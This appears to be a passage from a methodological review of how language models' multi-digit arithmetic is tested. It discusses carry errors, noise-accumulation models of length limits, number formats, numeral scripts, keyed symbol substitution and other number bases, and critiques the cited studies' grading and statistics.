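The remaining errors followed a different pattern. Of 81 wrong answers, 77 were off by one, and in 75 of those the wrong digit was the last in its token, where a carry arrives from the next token. The total number of carries in a sum made no clear difference. Bie and colleagues' results do not contradict this, because most carries are not borderline. Singh and Strouse argue that such regular errors suggest a systematic but flawed procedure rather than a loose match with similar sums in the training text.

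The effect of grouping can also be separated from the skill of adding. When worked examples led GPT-3.5 to repeat the sum with commas before answering, it did nearly as well as when the sum was given with commas. Writing only the answer with commas helped much less. Extra spaces, which gave the model more tokens to process but left the grouping unchanged, did not recover the lost accuracy either. The effect of grouping was smaller in the June 2023 version of GPT-4 but larger again in GPT-4 Turbo later that year, so a tester can't assume that a newer model is free of it.

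### Two accounts of how errors build up

Suppose a model gets every ordinary column right and fails independently on each borderline carry with probability p. Its chance of solving a sum with n borderline carries is then (1 − p)ⁿ. About a fifth of the columns in a random sum are borderline. With p = 0.02, the model would solve 92% of twenty-digit sums, which have about four such columns, and 68% of hundred-digit sums, which have about nineteen.

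Bie and colleagues tested this account on sums that had exactly fifteen borderline carries and were typically about 75 digits long. They counted how many of these carries a model got right before its first mistake. If the model has the same chance p of failing at each one, the probability that it gets exactly i right before its first mistake is p(1 − p)ⁱ. The counts followed this pattern closely for Gemma 3 27B and roughly for several other models, some of which were less likely to fail at the last borderline carry. But the account leaves out misalignments, which make up most of the errors of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

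Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that small errors accumulate over the course of an addition. They trace these errors to attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens as it writes the next one. Each step of an addition requires only two digits and a carry, but the model also gives a little weight to irrelevant digits. The more digits there are, the more the resulting errors can build up.

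They turn the idea into a formula in four steps:

1. They imagine an ideal model that never makes a mistake and treat the real one as a version of it with slightly wrong settings. The difference between the two outputs is an error with a size and a direction.
2. The real model writes a wrong token once the size of this error passes a threshold.
3. The largest error in a sum has q independent components, each drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. The number q stands for the directions in which the model could plausibly go wrong.
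4. The spread of the bell curve grows with the length of the numbers, c, as c to the power α. They set α to 1, so the spread doubles when the length doubles.

The accuracy is then the probability that the largest error stays below the threshold:

a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

Here γ(s, y) is the incomplete gamma function, the area under the curve tˢ⁻¹e⁻ᵗ from t = 0 to t = y, and Γ(s) is the area under the same curve from zero to infinity. If r is the noise rate, the average squared size of the error reaches the square of the threshold when rc² = 1, so accuracy drops steeply around a length of 1/√r.

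With q = 2, the formula reduces to 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)). The table compares it, for r = 0.0001, with independent errors at a fixed rate per digit, chosen so that both accounts give the same accuracy at 100 digits:

| Digits per number | Accumulated noise | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 200 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| 400 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| 2,000 | 0.0025 | 0.0001 |

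With accumulated noise, accuracy stays close to perfect for longer and then falls more steeply. A hundred sums of fifty digits would usually be enough to distinguish an accuracy of 0.98 from one of 0.80. A tester who used only sums of around 100 digits could not tell the two accounts apart.

The order reverses at extreme lengths. When c is very large, the upper limit y is close to zero, where e⁻ᵗ is almost 1, so the area is about y^(q/2) divided by q/2. Since y shrinks as c^(−2α), accuracy falls as c^(−αq). The paper's main text gives the exponent as −2αq, but the formula and the appendix both give −αq. With q = 2 and α = 1, doubling the length eventually divides the accuracy by four, whereas independent errors would square it. The difference has little practical use because accuracy is by then so low that measuring it would take thousands of sums.

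Setting α = 1 means assuming that the errors from different tokens reinforce one another. If the errors were unrelated, α would be 1/2. Raju and Netrapalli report that the two values fit their data equally well and that the best single value is 0.74. They prefer 1 because it gives smaller values of q, which are easier to interpret. Their curves therefore support the idea that noise grows with length, but don't show how the errors combine.

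### Where the noise formula fails

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight repetitive tasks with about 200,000 prompts, usually 200 for each length and model. They used three models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, all with thinking enabled. The formula fitted almost every curve well. On ordinary addition, it fitted the curves for Flash and DeepSeek R1 well but failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose accuracy varied erratically with length.

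They suspect that Pro uses different methods for different lengths, which would violate their first assumption. Tokenization is an unlikely cause, since Gemini 2.5 tokenizes each digit separately and Bie and colleagues found no cycle of three in its misalignments. If they are right, Pro's erratic curve is better evidence of length-specific methods than the small recovery that Yan and colleagues describe.

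To test this, Raju and Netrapalli wrote a prompt that prescribed an algorithm without using the word "addition". The model had to split each number into digits, reverse both lists, pair the digits, sum each pair, move the carries along, reverse the result and join the digits, writing down every step. With this prompt, Pro's accuracy followed the formula.

The change supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the new prompt also made the model write out far more of its work. The fitted value of q for Pro was 0.56, or about half a direction of error, which is hard to interpret.

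Prescribing the algorithm also helped the other two models. Raju and Netrapalli's fitted values imply that Flash's accuracy on sums fell to 50% at about 20 digits without the prescribed algorithm and at about 27 digits with it. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell to 50% at about 19 digits without it and about 36 with it. The steps in Raju and Netrapalli's prompt have the same form at every length, unlike the worked examples in Yan and colleagues' rule prompt.

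Raju and Netrapalli use these results to dispute two stronger claims. In 2023, Dziri and colleagues concluded from experiments with multiplication and other multi-step tasks that language models cannot compute functions built from many simple steps. That work predates today's reasoning models, and Raju and Netrapalli point out that written reasoning increases what a language model can compute. In 2025, Shojaee and colleagues described a collapse of reasoning in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving disks between pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one.

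Raju and Netrapalli gave their models an explicit rule for every move in a ten-disk version of this puzzle. They also shuffled the disks' labels so that the models could not recite a memorised solution. Accuracy still collapsed as the list of moves grew, and the formula still fitted. Raju and Netrapalli argue that the collapse came from small random errors rather than a failure to reason, since the models no longer had to work out a solution.

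This is a good reply to the claim that the models don't know what to do, but a weaker one to the claim that they can't do it, because a procedure that fails after twenty or thirty digits is not rule-based computation in the full sense. A good fit also doesn't identify the cause, since other processes could produce a similar curve.

Their multiplication experiment offers more direct evidence about the cause. They asked Flash to label each digit with its place (x⁰ for units, x¹ for tens and so on), multiply the labelled digits and turn the result back into a number. By the fitted values, the length at which Flash got half the products right rose from about 8 digits to about 17, which was longer than Gemini 2.5 Pro managed with the ordinary prompt. Such labels should help if a model loses accuracy by attending to the wrong digits, so the improvement supports that explanation. The labels should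 also reduce the misalignments that Bie and colleagues found in addition problems, although neither team has tested that.

### Answer modes and the length at which a model fails

The two studies cannot be compared point by point because they used different answer modes. Bie and colleagues asked for only the answer, though the models may still have reasoned without showing it. Raju and Netrapalli enabled thinking and, in the version with the algorithm, required every step in the reply. Both studies tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, but a difference between their curves could come from the answer mode, the prompt or the grading.

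The gap between setups can be large. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, also tested addition without code, with ten separate sums in each prompt. These are the lengths at which half the answers were wrong, with the range they obtained from four different formulas:

| Model | Digits per number | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 344 | 332–344 |
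| Claude 4 Sonnet | 244 | 232–247 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79 | 75–80 |
| Grok 4 | 73 | 68–73 |

Flash reached 79 digits here with ten sums at once, but only about 20 in Raju and Netrapalli's test with one sum at a time, which should be easier. The cause of the difference is unclear. A length limit evidently depends on the prompt and settings as well as the model, so a claim that a model "can add up to eighty digits" means little without them.

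Hou and colleagues left out replies from which they could not extract an answer. This affected up to 9% of the prompts for some models, mostly at long lengths, and could have made the models look better than they were. Counting these replies as wrong changed the half-accuracy lengths by only 5% at most, but any length test should include the same check.

Hou and colleagues' main result is that accuracy falls faster with length than a constant error rate allows, for every model and task they tried. They describe this as a rejection of independent errors, but it is compatible with Bie and colleagues' results. Bie and colleagues compared positions within sums of roughly the same length and found a steady risk of error, while Hou and colleagues compared sums of different lengths and found that the risk per digit rises with length. A model would produce both results if its errors were independent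 within a sum but more frequent in longer sums. A tester should therefore estimate p separately at each length and not extend a value measured on 75-digit sums to sums of 20 or 300 digits.

The exact shape of the fall in accuracy is still uncertain. Four two-parameter formulas fit Hou and colleagues' data about equally well, and all four fit much better than the constant-rate formula. This is the main reason for caution about Raju and Netrapalli's account, since formulas that assume nothing about attention might also fit the data.

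Carries cannot be the only cause of the fall in accuracy. Hou and colleagues also asked models to replace each letter in a string with the next one in a 13-letter alphabet, a task without carries. Gemini 2.5 Pro got half of these strings wrong at about 21 letters, a much shorter length than with digits. Another task combines two strings of symbols from quantum mechanics position by position. For this task, Hou and colleagues split each problem into two halves and had the model join the results. This raised the length at which Gemini 2.5 Pro got half the problems wrong from about 80 symbols to 136. The model could evidently perform the operation in strings where it would otherwise have failed.

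These results complicate Barman and colleagues' suggestion that a model isn't following a rule if its accuracy suddenly collapses. Accumulated noise produces a long stretch of near-perfect accuracy and then a steep fall, even though the method stays the same.

Where accuracy collapses may be more informative than how steeply it falls. Barman and colleagues trained models on additions up to a set length, then tested them on operands one to four digits longer. Models given the sums as plain text could be highly accurate within the training range, but their accuracy often dropped sharply just beyond it. A drop that begins where the training examples end suggests a method tied to those examples, because there is no reason for random errors to increase suddenly at that length.

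Marking the position of each digit improved a small Qwen model's results but didn't produce a reliable procedure. The markers show which digits belong together, but the model still has to do the carrying. Outsiders don't know how long the longest sums in commercial models' training data are, so they can't directly apply the test with longer numbers to those models.

### Newer models, repeated attempts and multiplication

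As late as August 2026, Ni wrote that frontier models routinely get sums of large whole numbers wrong. Ni lists length as one of four main classes of numerical failure, in which a model's procedure does not extend to operands longer than those in the training data.

Repeated attempts can show whether a model fails at random or on particular sums. Suppose a model gets 10% of forty-digit sums right on its first attempt. If it has a one-in-ten chance on every sum, it would get about 97% of them right at least once in 32 attempts. If it always solves the same tenth and never the rest, that share would stay at 10%. Researchers call the share of problems with at least one correct answer in k samples pass@k. Lucky guesses would inflate it on one-digit sums, but a model is very unlikely to guess a forty-digit answer.

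In October 2026, Liu, Wang and colleagues tested eight open reasoning models, including Qwen3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, on arithmetic with numbers of one to ten digits (*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, 2026). They used 50 problems for each length and operation, with 32 attempts at each problem. Models with similar accuracy on the first attempt could differ widely after repeated attempts. First-attempt accuracy alone therefore can't distinguish random slips, which fit a noisy procedure, from consistent failure on the same problems, which suggests a gap in the method.

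Language models can add much longer numbers than they can multiply. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), most models solve more than 90% of three-digit multiplications without written reasoning, but frontier models can't solve five-digit ones without it. Researchers therefore need to choose test lengths separately for each operation. A range from 1 to 100 digits suits addition, but models multiplying without written reasoning would score zero at nearly all of those lengths.

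Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, build on work by Wen and colleagues, who found that errors in ten-digit addition cluster where a carry is only just made or only just missed. Wen and colleagues measure this with a "carry potential", which is the digit sum of the next column to the right divided by 10, plus that of the column after it divided by 100, and so on. Rounding the potential down gives the carry. For the thousands column of 4827 + 3196, the potential is 0.9 + 0.11 + 0.013 = 1.023, so the carry is 1. With 3166 in place of 3196, the potential is 0.993 and the carry is 0. Both values are so close to 1 that a little noise could push either across it and make the thousands digit wrong by one.

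Bolton and colleagues looked for this pattern in 16,991 multiplications of one- to four-digit numbers, using five open models with about 0.8 to 3 billion parameters. They did not find it. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, its digit and the correct one were both odd or both even 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% expected by chance. Most errors were off by one only in the highest columns of the largest products. The Llama and Gemma models did not show the odd–even pattern, possibly because they got too few products right.

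The smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B scored higher overall than the 2B model, 60.8% against 56.4%, but showed a much weaker odd–even pattern. Models with similar accuracy can therefore make quite different errors. Nearly half of the problems were products of two two-digit numbers, so the overall scores depend heavily on that size. Gemma 4 E2B solved 40% of these but only 2.6% of the products of two three-digit numbers.

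## Testing with other symbols, scripts and number formats

Unlike a test with longer numbers, which adds steps to the calculation, a notation test changes only how the sum is written. A model with notation invariance should score the same on both versions. But the model has to read the new notation and often has to write its answer in it, so a drop in accuracy can come from the reading or writing as well as from the arithmetic.

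Here are four ways to rewrite 4827 + 3196, starting with the mildest:

| Change | New form | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Separators | 4,827 + 3,196 | The effect of digit grouping and punctuation |
| Another numeral script | ४८२७ + ३१९६ | How far the skill depends on the most common digits |
| Arbitrary symbols with a key | hray + idce | Whether the model can apply a key from the prompt |
| Symbols with a misleading meaning | 5938 + 4207 | How far a familiar meaning interferes with the stated one |

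In the last row, each digit stands for the digit one lower, and 0 stands for 9. The right answer is therefore 9134, although the numbers would add up to 10145 in ordinary notation.

### Separators and number formats

Separators can change how a tokenizer groups digits without changing the digits. Besides the commas that helped GPT-3.5, Singh and Strouse tried separators in the wrong places, writing 8302080 as 830,208,0. This added as many tokens as ordinary commas but kept the digits grouped from the left. Accuracy did not recover and often fell further. GPT-3.5 sometimes filled the short last group with zeros, which would turn 830,208,0 into 830,208,000. It was then adding the wrong numbers, so a wrong answer did not necessarily mean it had added badly.

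Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *1,729 vs. १७२९*, tested models on six number formats from around the world and twenty numeral scripts. They began with 500 problems in addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. They dropped 109 problems that had very large numbers and that every model failed in a trial, and 55 that did not fit the six formats. The remaining 336 have operands of one to eight digits, some of them decimals. The prompts asked for only the answer. Most of the results are for four large models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o (the August 2024 version), Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B.

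Reddy and colleagues estimated the effect of each format with a logistic regression, which models the odds of a correct answer. The odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, so an accuracy of 90% means odds of 9. Each feature of a problem has a coefficient b and multiplies the odds by e^b. The format 922.436,38 has a coefficient of −2.259, so it multiplies the odds by about 0.104. Odds of 9 would fall to 0.94, which lowers the accuracy from 90% to 48%.

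The table applies the same calculation to every format. The shares come from samples of four public collections of training text.

| Format | Share of formatted numbers (%) | Odds multiplied by | Accuracy if the first format gives 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 922,436.38 | 63.3 | 1 | 90 |
| 922 436.38 | 8.3 | 0.37 | 77 |
| 922'436,38 | 2.1 | 0.28 | 71 |
| 9,22,436.38 | 9.5 | 0.26 | 70 |
| 922 436,38 | 10.2 | 0.23 | 68 |
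| 922.436,38 | 6.6 | 0.10 | 48 |

Rarity alone does not explain the order, because models handled the apostrophe format better than three others even though it is the rarest. Reddy and colleagues point out that groups of digits separated by periods often appear in IP addresses, the numbers that identify computers on a network, and nobody calculates with those. A simpler explanation is that the last format swaps the roles of the comma and the period, so 4.359 means more than four thousand in much of Europe but a little over four in the United States. This makes the format more like a misleading symbol than an unfamiliar one.

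A tester can check for this kind of misreading by looking at the wrong answer it produces. The correct answer to 922.436,38 + 4.359 is 926.795,38, but a model that reads the second number as a decimal would answer 922.440,739. Reddy and colleagues classify any wrong value as an arithmetic error, whether the model misread a decimal point or missed a carry. They found that such errors were the main failure of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o in this format, and concluded that these models understood the notation and sometimes miscalculated. Their categories cannot establish that conclusion because they don't separate misreading from miscalculation.

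In the easiest version of the task, models could answer in any format. Requiring the same format as the question multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.45. Compared with this stricter task without a hint, a hint that named the separators roughly doubled the odds, and two worked examples multiplied them by about twelve, enough to raise an accuracy of 50% to 92%. The examples showed the model how to round as well as how to punctuate, so part of their gain may come from rounding. Reddy and colleagues call the hint's effect negligible, but their regression compares the hint with the version that accepted any format.

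Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on formatted numbers even when it could answer in any format. Reddy and colleagues suggest that its one-digit tokens are part of the reason. In their regression, each additional token per digit multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.60. But Qwen3 4B also gives each digit its own token, and it did best among the small models, with peak scores close to those of the large ones. In Hou and colleagues' test, Gemini 2.5 Pro could add numbers with hundreds of digits, so its trouble with numbers of up to eight digits more likely comes from the prompt, the settings or the grading than from adding.

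### When the grading program causes the drop

*Same Quantity, Different Answer* (Atta-Duncan, 2026) shows how large a grading effect can be. The test has 3,600 short word problems written in several equivalent forms, for instance with 3/4 in one version and 0.75 in another. Atta-Duncan ran it on five open-model setups: Qwen3.5-4B, two compressed versions of Qwen3.5-9B, GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral Small 4.

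When numbers were in scientific notation, such as 8.23 × 10³, most answers were right, but the initial grading put accuracy between 0.5% and 34.7%. The grading program accepted 1.494e4 but rejected 1.494 × 10^4, a restriction the prompt had not mentioned. After Atta-Duncan converted the rejected answers to the accepted form, accuracy was between 88.6% and 99.6%. Most of Qwen3.5-9B's remaining failures were replies that reached the length limit before the answer.

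Some drops remained after the correction. Fractions lowered the accuracy of the Qwen models by 6 to 8 percentage points and that of Mistral Small 4 by about 9. Mistral Small 4 also got only 69.9% of problems right when the quantities were in a smaller unit than the answer required. One problem asked for the total length in metres of 11 boards of 330 centimetres each. The model multiplied 11 by 330 and answered 3630 metres instead of 36.3. Of its 301 wrong answers on such problems, 265 were off by exactly a power of ten, which suggests that the model usually calculated correctly but left out the conversion.

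Atta-Duncan also counted the problems that a model solved in every form. The five setups solved 96.9% to 99.6% of the problems in the ordinary form, but only 84.8% to 98.1% in every form. This count tests notation invariance more strictly than comparing averages, because gains on some problems can hide losses on others in an average.

### Other numeral scripts

Many scripts write decimal numbers with their own digits. In Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, 4827 is ४८२७, and a reader who knows the ten digits can add in the usual way. Reddy and colleagues rewrote their 336 problems in twenty such scripts. The scripts range from Perso-Arabic, which supplied about 12% of the digits in the sampled training text, to Balinese, Javanese and Osmanya, which did not appear in the samples.

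They first tested reading. Each model had to name the script of 30 expressions per script and to translate 30 numbers per script into ordinary digits. These are the average scores they report:

| Model | Naming the script (%) | Translating into ordinary digits (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96 | 92 |
| GPT-4o | 94 | 89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94 | 89 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95 | 77 |

The scores for the individual scripts imply slightly higher translation averages, from 82% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o. In nine scripts, including Devanagari, Bengali and Thai, none of the four models made a mistake on either task. Most failures came from a few scripts. For example, three models failed to identify Osmanya, a script for Somali, more than half the time, and several confused it with Osage, a Native American script.

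Arithmetic was far worse, with accuracy falling by roughly 66% to 87% on average when the operands changed from ordinary digits to another script. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored lowest. Reading errors can't explain a fall of this size. If a model translates each operand correctly 94% of the time and solves 95% of problems in ordinary digits, it should solve about 84% of them in the new script (0.94² × 0.95 ≈ 0.84).

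Two features of the task could explain much of the difference. The model had to answer in the same script as the question, so the program would mark 8023 wrong if the correct answer was ८०२३. The translation test ran only in the other direction, so it did not measure this skill. The prompt also asked for the answer alone, so the model could not write out the translated sum before adding.

Reddy and colleagues also report that naming and translation scores are strongly correlated, at 0.70, and infer that models mistranslate mainly when they fail to recognise the script. However, GPT-4o and the small Llama 3.1 8B each have identical naming and translation scores for all twenty scripts. GPT-4o, for example, scores 93% on both tasks for Lao and 47% on both for Osmanya. The two tasks used different items, so this many exact matches are very unlikely to be chance, and the scores need checking.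 The broad finding that large models can read most scripts does not depend on the correlation.

#### The size of each effect

For the arithmetic results, Reddy and colleagues ran a second regression. It leaves out Gemini 2.5 Pro, because its accuracy was too low, and five scripts on which models often scored zero. The estimates therefore describe three models and fifteen scripts, and they understate the overall drop. Here are some of the effects, again for a model that would get 90% right in ordinary digits:

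| Script | Share of digits (%) | Coefficient | Odds multiplied by | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perso-Arabic | 12.2 | −1.287 | 0.28 | 71 |
| Devanagari | 9.1 | −1.995 | 0.14 | 55 |
| Kannada | 0.2 | −2.020 | 0.13 | 54 |
| Thai | 0.4 | −2.233 | 0.11 | 49 |
| Malayalam | 0.4 | −3.118 | 0.04 | 28 |
| Tamil | 0.1 | −3.406 | 0.03 | 23 |

Models tend to do better with scripts that are common in training text, but they do about as well with Kannada as with Devanagari, which has fifty times Kannada's share of that text. Chinese has the largest penalty, with a coefficient of −3.544, but it is a different kind of test. Its numbers contain characters for ten, hundred, thousand and ten thousand, so the model has to handle a different way of composing numbers as well as different symbols.

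Tokenization explains only a small part of the drop. Each additional token per digit multiplied the odds by 0.82, and the penalty for Thai is as large as the penalty for eleven additional tokens per digit. A Thai digit takes three bytes in the standard text encoding, so a tokenizer that splits text into bytes would use at most three tokens for it.

Number length had little effect in the other scripts. Each additional digit in the operands multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.97, an effect too small to distinguish from chance. The figure in the regression on formats was 0.86. If the models had read the digits correctly but made occasional mistakes in single columns, longer numbers should have been clearly harder. The weak effect fits a failure that affects the whole problem, such as answering in the wrong script, better than an accumulation of small errors.

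#### The digit key and missing context

Reddy and colleagues tried several ways of helping the models. Naming the script in the prompt made no noticeable difference. The regression gives these effects for the other changes, compared with a prompt in English:

| Change to the prompt | Coefficient | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Operator word in the language of the script | 0.369 | 1.45 |
| Whole prompt in that language | 0.238 | 1.27 |
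| Whole prompt in that language, with a digit key | 0.581 | 1.79 |

The digit key, a list that matches each symbol to an ordinary digit, gave the largest improvement, but the prompt with the key also changed the language. Compared with the same prompt without a key, the key multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.41. Together, the key and the language change would raise an accuracy of 30% only to 43%. By this estimate, they recover much less than half of the penalty for every script in the regression except Perso-Arabic.

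*Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (Bhattacharya, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2025) also found a benefit from familiar operators. It gave models puzzles about how languages build their number words. Writing the hidden operations explicitly helped substantially and reliably only when the operator was a familiar symbol such as +, rather than an unfamiliar symbol or a random word, though o1-mini solved almost everything in any form. Keeping the plus sign therefore helps a tester isolate the effect of changing the digits.

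Reddy and colleagues conclude from these results that many of the failures come from missing context for reading unusual notation more than from an inability to calculate. The evidence is strong for formats, since two worked examples nearly removed the problem in some cases. It is more indirect for scripts. The models could read most of the digits, but the key helped only moderately, and the experiment with worked examples covered only formats.

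*ArabicNumBench* (Alhumud, Alhammadi and Khan, 2026) suggests that examples can matter just as much for scripts. It tested 71 models on reading numbers in Arabic text, some written in Eastern Arabic digits and some in ordinary ones. The average score was 28.76% without examples and 74.45% with three. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 28.57% without examples, 99.05% with three, and 30.48% when the examples also showed reasoning. It can evidently read the numbers, so its low scores must come largely from the form of its answers or from the grading. When a reply lacked the expected markers, the grading program could use the last number in it, which was not necessarily the model's answer.

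A drop in accuracy on an unfamiliar script shows that the model is less useful to people who write numbers that way, which matters in itself. Given these results, though, a tester can conclude from the drop that the model lacks a procedure for adding only if they have also checked that it can read the operands and write the answer in that script.

### Meaningless and misleading symbols with a key

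When a test uses a real script, it is unclear how often the model has seen that script's digits. Invented symbols remove most of this uncertainty, and a key in the prompt supplies the context that Reddy and colleagues found missing. De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues used this design in *Semantic Deception*. They told the model that a calculation would use new symbols, gave it a table with a symbol for each digit, the plus sign and the equals sign, and then gave it the sum to solve. They accepted correct answers in either ordinary digits or the new symbols.

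They varied how much the symbols meant. At the first level, each symbol is a nonsense string. At the second, it is a random word. At the third, the words of the sum form a sentence, and at the fourth they form a request that a chatbot would normally answer. The requests call for either a longer text or a single word. This is how the sum 854 + 936 = appears at each level, with the percentage of correct answers over all sums at that level:

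| Symbols | 854 + 936 = | o1 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense strings | ahxa rcxxy rnc d fnx uwnr zygi ukavy | 100 | 100 | 96 | 94 |
| Random words | work sum feast competence knock evolution find hunting | 100 | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Sentence | the cat jumped over a garden fence . | 100 | 100 | 82 | 82 |
| Request for a text | write code for a basic HTML webpage template | 100 | 94 | 60 | 60 |
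| Question with a one-word answer | how do you say strawberry in Spanish ? | 94 | 88 | 40 | 40 |

In the last row, "how do you" stands for 854, "say" for the plus sign, "strawberry in Spanish" for 936 and the question mark for the equals sign. A model can fail by answering "fresa" or by adding incorrectly. GPT-4o always attempted the sum, but its accuracy fell from 94% to 40%. By contrast, o1 answered the Spanish question instead of the sum in 6% of cases at the last level, but every sum it attempted was right.

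The comparison between levels is better controlled than most because the five sums stay the same and only the symbols change. However, with only five sums and ten attempts at each, a score of 94% means 47 correct answers out of 50, and one troublesome sentence can change the score by 20 points. One sentence asks for the next number in the sequence "three six nine", where "three" stands for 0 and "six" for 4, and in others a comma stands for a digit. These peculiarities could contribute a good deal to the low scores at the last level.

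The sums are also easy. No digit appears twice among the operands of any sum, because a natural sentence could not repeat words freely. One sum, 652 + 9301, has no carries. The test measures how well a model translates and adds short numbers under distraction. The numbers are shorter than those on which models of that period began to make many mistakes in ordinary digits.

#### The figures for DeepSeek-R1

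DeepSeek-R1's scores match GPT-4o's exactly at four of the five levels. If the two models had the same underlying accuracy and every answer were independent, four such matches would occur about once in ten thousand experiments. They would be less surprising if each model always solved some of the five sums and always failed the others, because a score of 60% would then mean three sums solved and 40% would mean two. A copying error could also explain the matches. The models' other results differ, as R1 attempted only 74% of the sums at the last level while GPT-4o attempted all of them.

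R1's results cannot support a strong conclusion until someone checks these scores against the original answers. The paper argues that written reasoning may make models more vulnerable to misleading words, partly because R1 did worse than DeepSeek-V3 and partly because only the two reasoning models, o1 and R1, ever answered the sentence. But V3 also wrote out its reasoning, and over all five levels it was right in 241 of 250 cases, compared with 247 for o1. The three failures of o1 show that the distraction can mislead a strong model, but they are too few to show that reasoning makes models more vulnerable.

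#### How newer models treat stated meanings

The models in this test date from late 2024 and early 2025, and more recent evidence comes from a test that used words instead of sums. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) tested three models on 1,244 questions in which the prompt gives a word a new meaning. GPT-6 Astra followed the new meaning in 99.8% of cases, GPT-5.6 Terra in 95.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 63.0%. By November 2026, the best models almost always followed a stated redefinition in this kind of question, but others still often failed.

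Wu and Xiao also withheld the definitions in a separate set of questions. GPT-6 Astra got 36.5% of the questions about redefined common words wrong, compared with 12.7% for invented words. De Leeuw and colleagues found that familiar symbols also caused more errors than meaningless ones when a key was present, at least for GPT-4o. To measure how well a model handles new symbols, testers should therefore start with meaningless ones and test misleading ones separately.

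### Translating back or calculating in the new symbols

Some language models can handle remapped digits. With nonsense strings in place of digits, four models from at least two developers scored between 94% and 100%, although they had almost certainly never seen the strings used that way. Two of them, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, did badly on Yan and colleagues' letter-coded sums, which came without a key and required an answer in letters. With a key, a model can translate the operands and then work in digits, so the new symbols matter only at the start.

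Reddy and colleagues' test lies between these two. The model may already know the digits, and one version of the prompt includes a key, but the model has to answer in the original script and without written working. These restrictions may explain why GPT-4o could add with nonsense strings but lost most of its accuracy with real numerals it could read. An experiment could test this explanation by giving the same sums in the same script under four conditions, with the answer in ordinary digits or in the script, and with or without written working.

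Translation is a legitimate way to solve the problem. A person with a key would do the same, and the method works for operands of any length. Providing the key also rules out unread notation as an explanation for failure. But a high score is little evidence of how the model adds. After translating ahxa rcxxy rnc into 854, the model might add by the school method or by the same heuristics that it uses for any short sum.

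A stricter test would use symbols that the model can't translate into familiar ones. *In-Context Algebra* (2025) does this with tokens that have no fixed meaning and can refer to different things in different sequences. A model then has to work out from the examples it is given how the tokens combine. Sums with remapped digits don't meet this condition, because a model can always translate them back into ordinary digits. A reasoning model may do so in hidden working, even if the prompt tells it to calculate in the new symbols.

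## Testing in other number bases

If a test replaces each digit with a new symbol, a model can translate the symbols back into digits and add as usual. Changing the base keeps the familiar digits but changes the carry rule. In base 7, the digits run from 0 to 6, a column carries when its sum reaches seven, and the places from right to left are ones, sevens and forty-nines.

In base 7, 66 + 50 is 146. The units give 6 + 0 = 6. The next column gives 6 + 5, which is eleven, or one seven and four left over, so we write 4 and carry 1. Decimal addition gives 116, which is also a valid base-7 number and so doesn't look wrong. A tester can work out both sums in advance and recognise from the answer alone when a model has treated the numbers as decimal.

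Some sums cannot show whether a model is wrongly treating the numbers as decimal. For example, 23 + 31 is 54 in both base 7 and base 10, because no column adds up to seven or more. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) uses maths problems rewritten in base 9. The researchers had a program solve these problems as if the numbers were decimal, and discarded any problem where this gave the accepted answer.

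### The 2023 test and its controls

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, introduced the base change as one of eleven tasks with altered rules. They reasoned that a model with a general procedure should do about as well under the new rule as under the usual one, if both are equally hard. They gave four models 1,000 sums of two-digit numbers in each of five bases and kept only sums whose answer differs from the decimal one.

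A model might also fail because it has not taken in which base it should use. To control for this, Wu and colleagues asked each model which number comes next after a given one. Half of the 200 questions in each base used numbers ending in the highest digit, where the count has to carry, and half used numbers ending in 0. These are the results for two of the models, in versions from March 2023, as percentages of correct answers:

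| Base | GPT-4, plain prompt | GPT-4, "step by step" | GPT-4, next number | GPT-3.5, "step by step" | GPT-3.5, next number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.3 | 60.2 | 98.0 | 12.6 | 96.5 |
| 9 | 23.4 | 38.6 | 90.0 | 9.8 | 77.0 |
| 10 | 100.0 | 98.2 | 100.0 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| 11 | 38.4 | 56.5 | 91.0 | 2.7 | 56.0 |
| 16 | 63.0 | 74.0 | 100.0 | 17.7 | 95.5 |

A model that ignored the base would still get about half of the check's questions right, because the number after 40, for example, is 41 in all of these bases. Claude 1.3 and PaLM 2, the other two models, scored 47.5% and 53.5% on the check in base 9, so they may have failed at base-9 sums only because they kept counting in base 10.

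GPT-3.5's base-8 result is harder to dismiss. To score 96.5% on the check, the model must have answered at least 93% of the harder half correctly, yet it solved only about one base-8 sum in eight. It could give 10 as the number after 7 but seldom applied this when adding. Counting past 7 takes less knowledge than adding 7 + 5, so the check can rule out that the model ignored the instruction to use base 8, but not that it hadn't learned base-8 sums.

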